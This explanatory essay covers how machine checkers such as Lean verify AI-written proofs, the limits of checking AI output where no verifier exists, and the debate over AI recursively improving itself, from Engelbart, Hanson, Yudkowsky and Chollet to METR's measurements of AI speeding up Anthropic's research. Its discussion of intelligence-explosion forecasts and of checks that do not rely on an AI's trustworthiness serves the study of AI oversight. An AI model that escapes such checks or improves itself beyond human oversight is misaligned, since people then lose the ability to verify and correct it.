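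Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers established that all 175,187 files compiled, that the final theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

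The kernel has no number theory built in and couldn't have found any part of the proof. It doesn't have to be as capable as Claude, and its check doesn't rely on Claude being trustworthy, because it tests only whether one line follows from others. People still have to confirm that the theorem Lean has checked is the one they care about, which a mathematician can do in an afternoon. Here, the theorem is that every zero of Riemann's zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

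People can therefore use Lean to check whether the proof is right, but understanding why it is right is taking longer. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Aaronson helped formulate a conjecture about the power of quantum computers, and UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that he accepts the AI's proof, which has been checked in Lean, without fully understanding it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP in an interview published as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have much preferred a human to refute it. He explained that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, which is often worth more than the solution.

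Lean also depends on someone stating the problem correctly. Anthropic recently published a 70-page paper, with a Claude model as its author, that proves a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how hard certain algebraic expressions are to compute. According to its documentation, no human mathematician has checked the proof, and Lean can't verify that the formal statements capture everything claimed in the paper. This gap is usually narrow in mathematics, because mathematicians have spent centuries learning to say exactly what they mean, but nobody has written down what makes a tax system fair in a form that a proof checker could verify.

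Some tasks fall between mathematics and taxes because their results can be only partly checked. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits that needed fewer components than the best published designs in seven of eight cases. A separate program scored each design and tested it on samples of possible inputs. Passing such tests is good evidence that a circuit always works, but not proof. If a design fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. In physics, even a perfect calculation still has to be tested by experiment.

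Many of the things people want from AI have no such checker. If a system recommends merging two hospitals, the managers can check the costs with a spreadsheet and the references with a search engine, but neither tool can check whether the merger is a good idea. The results may take ten years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened without the merger. The managers could ask a second AI system to criticize the first, which helps if it finds something they can confirm for themselves, such as a ward counted twice. But if the two systems disagree about how the nurses will react, the managers have to rely on their own judgment.

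Even where good checkers exist, people may struggle to keep up. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and that mathematicians now have thousands of pages of proofs to go through. Impagliazzo expects that from now on AI will do most of the solving and people will verify and explain, but only "until next year, when AI progresses further". In the Fermat project, the Claude agents were already checking one another's statements.

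## Whether AI differs because it can improve itself

AI systems already do part of the work of developing the next ones. Many people regard this as the real difference between AI and earlier tools such as the axe, which never helped anyone think of a better version. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than every engineer at designing machines, so it could design its own successor. If the successor were better still at design, AI could far surpass people without needing them to invent each improvement.

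### Tools that made tools

People have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Early humans shaped hand axes by striking them with other stones. Machinists used lathes to cut the screws for new lathes, and a lathe with a more accurate screw made more accurate parts. Nobody could place the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand, so engineers design each generation of computers on the one before. On this view, AI only continues this process.

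A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion, Magic* objected that many important innovations gave people something new that they could deliberately change, and that each of these made it easier to improve everything else. The commenter asked why only changes to the design of minds should count as "recursive", meaning that the output of a process feeds back into the process. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about much the same question, using the example of a man who had deliberately tried to build such a loop.

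### Engelbart's loop

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote a report on using computers to make people better at solving hard problems. He wanted the researchers who built the system to be its first users. A group of four to six programmers would develop tools to help with their own programming, then use those tools to develop better ones. Programmers suited the plan because it is easy to check whether a program works, and because the research would need a lot of programs.

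Forty years later, Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, divided an organization's work into three levels. For a carmaker, A is building cars, B is improving how it builds them, and C is getting better at making those improvements. Engelbart accepted that the returns on B eventually diminish, but he thought money spent on C would achieve more, because a gain there raises the returns on B, which raise the returns on A. He never meant to remove people from this process. He contrasted augmentation with automation, and gave the shovel and the bulldozer as examples of augmentation, since neither digs by itself.

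In *Engelbart as UberTool?* (November 2008), Hanson used this project to test his idea of UberTool, an imagined firm whose tools would improve one another so quickly that it more or less took over the world. Engelbart's team looked like the best candidate there had ever been. It understood what computers could do years before almost anyone else, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be expected to race ahead of the world when Engelbart's team couldn't.

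Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop still ran through human brains, which the tools left unchanged. Suppose Engelbart expects a word processor to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent, because most of the work is thinking of something good to write. A small team also gets most of its technology from outsiders. If it makes 1 percent of the technology it relies on, becoming 50 percent better at making technology speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent.

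Yudkowsky compared this to running a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on its own source code. The new compiler may be 50 percent faster, but it is no better at finding further improvements, so repeating the process gains nothing. *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, a later discussion post, summarizes his point that the mouse raised productivity but did much less to improve people's ability to raise it further.

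Yudkowsky invented these figures. The commenter on *Recursion, Magic* found it hard to believe that computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive since the 1950s, especially at creating computer tools. The example of chip design shows that this complaint is fair. Yudkowsky agreed that computers had fed back into progress, but thought the effect had been broad and slow and had become part of ordinary economic growth.

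Hanson also thinks a shift to faster growth may be overdue. He counts four earlier ones, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and thinks that after a fifth the economy could double in between a week and a month. But he doubted that one small group would get there far ahead of everyone else. Engelbart's failure is good evidence for that doubt, but much weaker evidence about whether AI in general could speed up its own development, because Engelbart's tools never did the inventing.

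### A civilization that already improves itself

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader argument in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that human intelligence resides mostly in civilization rather than in brains, and that our environment is the current bottleneck. Civilization already improves itself by using what it knows to learn more, and it has not produced an intelligence explosion. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep growing as civilization and AI advance, but linearly, as he thinks science does.

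Chollet doesn't deny that self-improvement happens. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he says that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but when they improve one part of a system, "another part of the system becomes a bottleneck". For example, a laboratory that buys a robot to run its experiments ten times as fast will soon have more results than its scientists can read.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) notes that people in 1517 would, in some sense, have seen the civilization of 2017 as having magic. Whether civilization has "exploded" therefore depends on the period one looks at. Civilization's history also can't be used to predict what happens when something other than a human brain does the thinking, because its self-improvement loop has always run through human brains, as Engelbart's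 did.

Chollet's point about bottlenecks still holds despite this objection. Even if machines did all the thinking, progress might have to wait for experiments, chips or electricity. How long it would have to wait is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the history of civilization.

### Two quantities

Nobody in this debate denies that tools help improve other tools or that AI helps develop AI. People disagree about how much of the improvement process still depends on humans, and whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder.

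Amdahl's law, which limits what a company gains by adding workers, applies to people's share of the loop too. If people keep doing a fixed part of the work at their usual speed, and everything else has to wait for them, then even infinitely fast machines can't beat this limit:

> greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ people's share of the original work

If people still do a tenth of the work, automating the rest can make the whole job go at most ten times as fast. The writers in Yudkowsky's example still do about 98 percent of the work, so even a perfect word processor would make them only about 2 percent faster. This limit disappears only when people do none of the work.

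Even then, progress could level off. Suppose an AI system starts with a score of 100, and its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points. The table shows what happens if each later gain is 1.2 times the previous one, and if each is 0.8 times the previous one.

| Round | Gain at 1.2 times | Score | Gain at 0.8 times | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 110 | 10.0 | 110 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 122 | 8.0 | 118 |
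| 3 | 14.4 | 136 | 6.4 | 124 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 174 | 4.1 | 134 |
| 10 | 51.6 | 360 | 1.3 | 145 |
| 20 | 319.5 | 1,967 | 0.1 | 149 |

Both systems improve themselves in every round, but one reaches almost twenty times its original score, while the other can never pass 150. After three rounds their scores differ by only 12 points, so someone using an imprecise test could easily mistake one case for the other. If each gain were as large as the last, the score would rise in a straight line, which is roughly what Chollet expects.

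The length of each round matters too. If each round yields 1.2 times the gain of the one before but takes twice as long, the rate of progress drops by 40 percent each round.

The ratio could plausibly be above or below 1. A better AI researcher should find improvements that a worse one would miss, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If so, a flood of AI-written research might bury the best ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen, but points out that the risk isn't unique to AI research.

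### How much of the work AI can do

METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated in early 2025 that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every seven months, or growing about tenfold in two years. A more recent METR report gives its conclusion in its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

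Longer time horizons suggest that people can hand AI more of the work of building AI systems, much of which is programming. They don't show that AI caused the progress, since companies have also been spending more on chips and data. Yudkowsky observed in his reply to Chollet that Go programs had recently improved very fast without anything he would call self-improvement.

The measurements are also rough. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was above the previous trend, but that METR's range for it was 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks with clear right answers make the models look more capable than they are. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that he says show AI managing only much shorter tasks in real work. He says that at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more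 slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

A long time horizon also doesn't show that AI can supply new ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but notes that benchmarks cover only narrow tasks of that kind. Its two case studies offer early evidence that agents can't yet do more open-ended research, so people would still have to do that part of the self-improvement loop. Two cases are not many, though, and a company could also benefit from many small improvements that don't require open-ended research.

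The companies' own accounts largely agree. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company still set the goal of an engineering task but no longer need to supply the method. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue. Even if that judgment were only a tenth of the work, it would limit the speed-up to ten times, provided the rest of the work had to wait for it.

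Nobody knows the real fraction. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each. Epoch, a research group, based the ratings on its own judgment and says it may have missed some tasks. Repeating the exercise every year would still show whether people's share is shrinking.

### Inside one company

The best evidence that AI is already helping to improve AI comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, until late October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI,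 an estimate that is also very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have sped up by about a fifth without AI's help.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it has lasted. The estimate may still be too high, because METR's main index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

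People remain heavily involved. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom contributes on its own. In informal votes, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considers very weak evidence. Even if those estimates are accurate, a company could be only twice as fast overall if about 45 percent of its work hasn't sped up at all.

*My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's study, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The company gains less than the individual engineer because engineering is only one part of the research, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output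 only up to a fixed limit.

METR's result is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, but it doesn't yet show which column of the table we are in. According to Rodriguez, the line of Anthropic's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. Yudkowsky's compiler, which gets faster only once, would produce one bend followed by a steeper straight line. Gains that keep growing would make the line keep curving upward. There is a hint of this upward curve in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which notes that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the margin of error on the second figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the change could easily be noise.

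In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. According to Zvi, METR's report has led many people to expect faster progress, and a naive extrapolation suggests that the full loop may be less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But those data come from a company where people still do much of the work, so we can't tell from them how large the gains will be once people stop.

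Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on less reliable data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. For example, a company could give two similar teams the same computing budget but let only one use the company's latest model, then repeat the comparison with each new model to see whether the advantage grows.

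For now, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. According to Zvi, the parts that Anthropic removed from the public report include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and is not confident in that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defends withholding the details because they might help others go faster.
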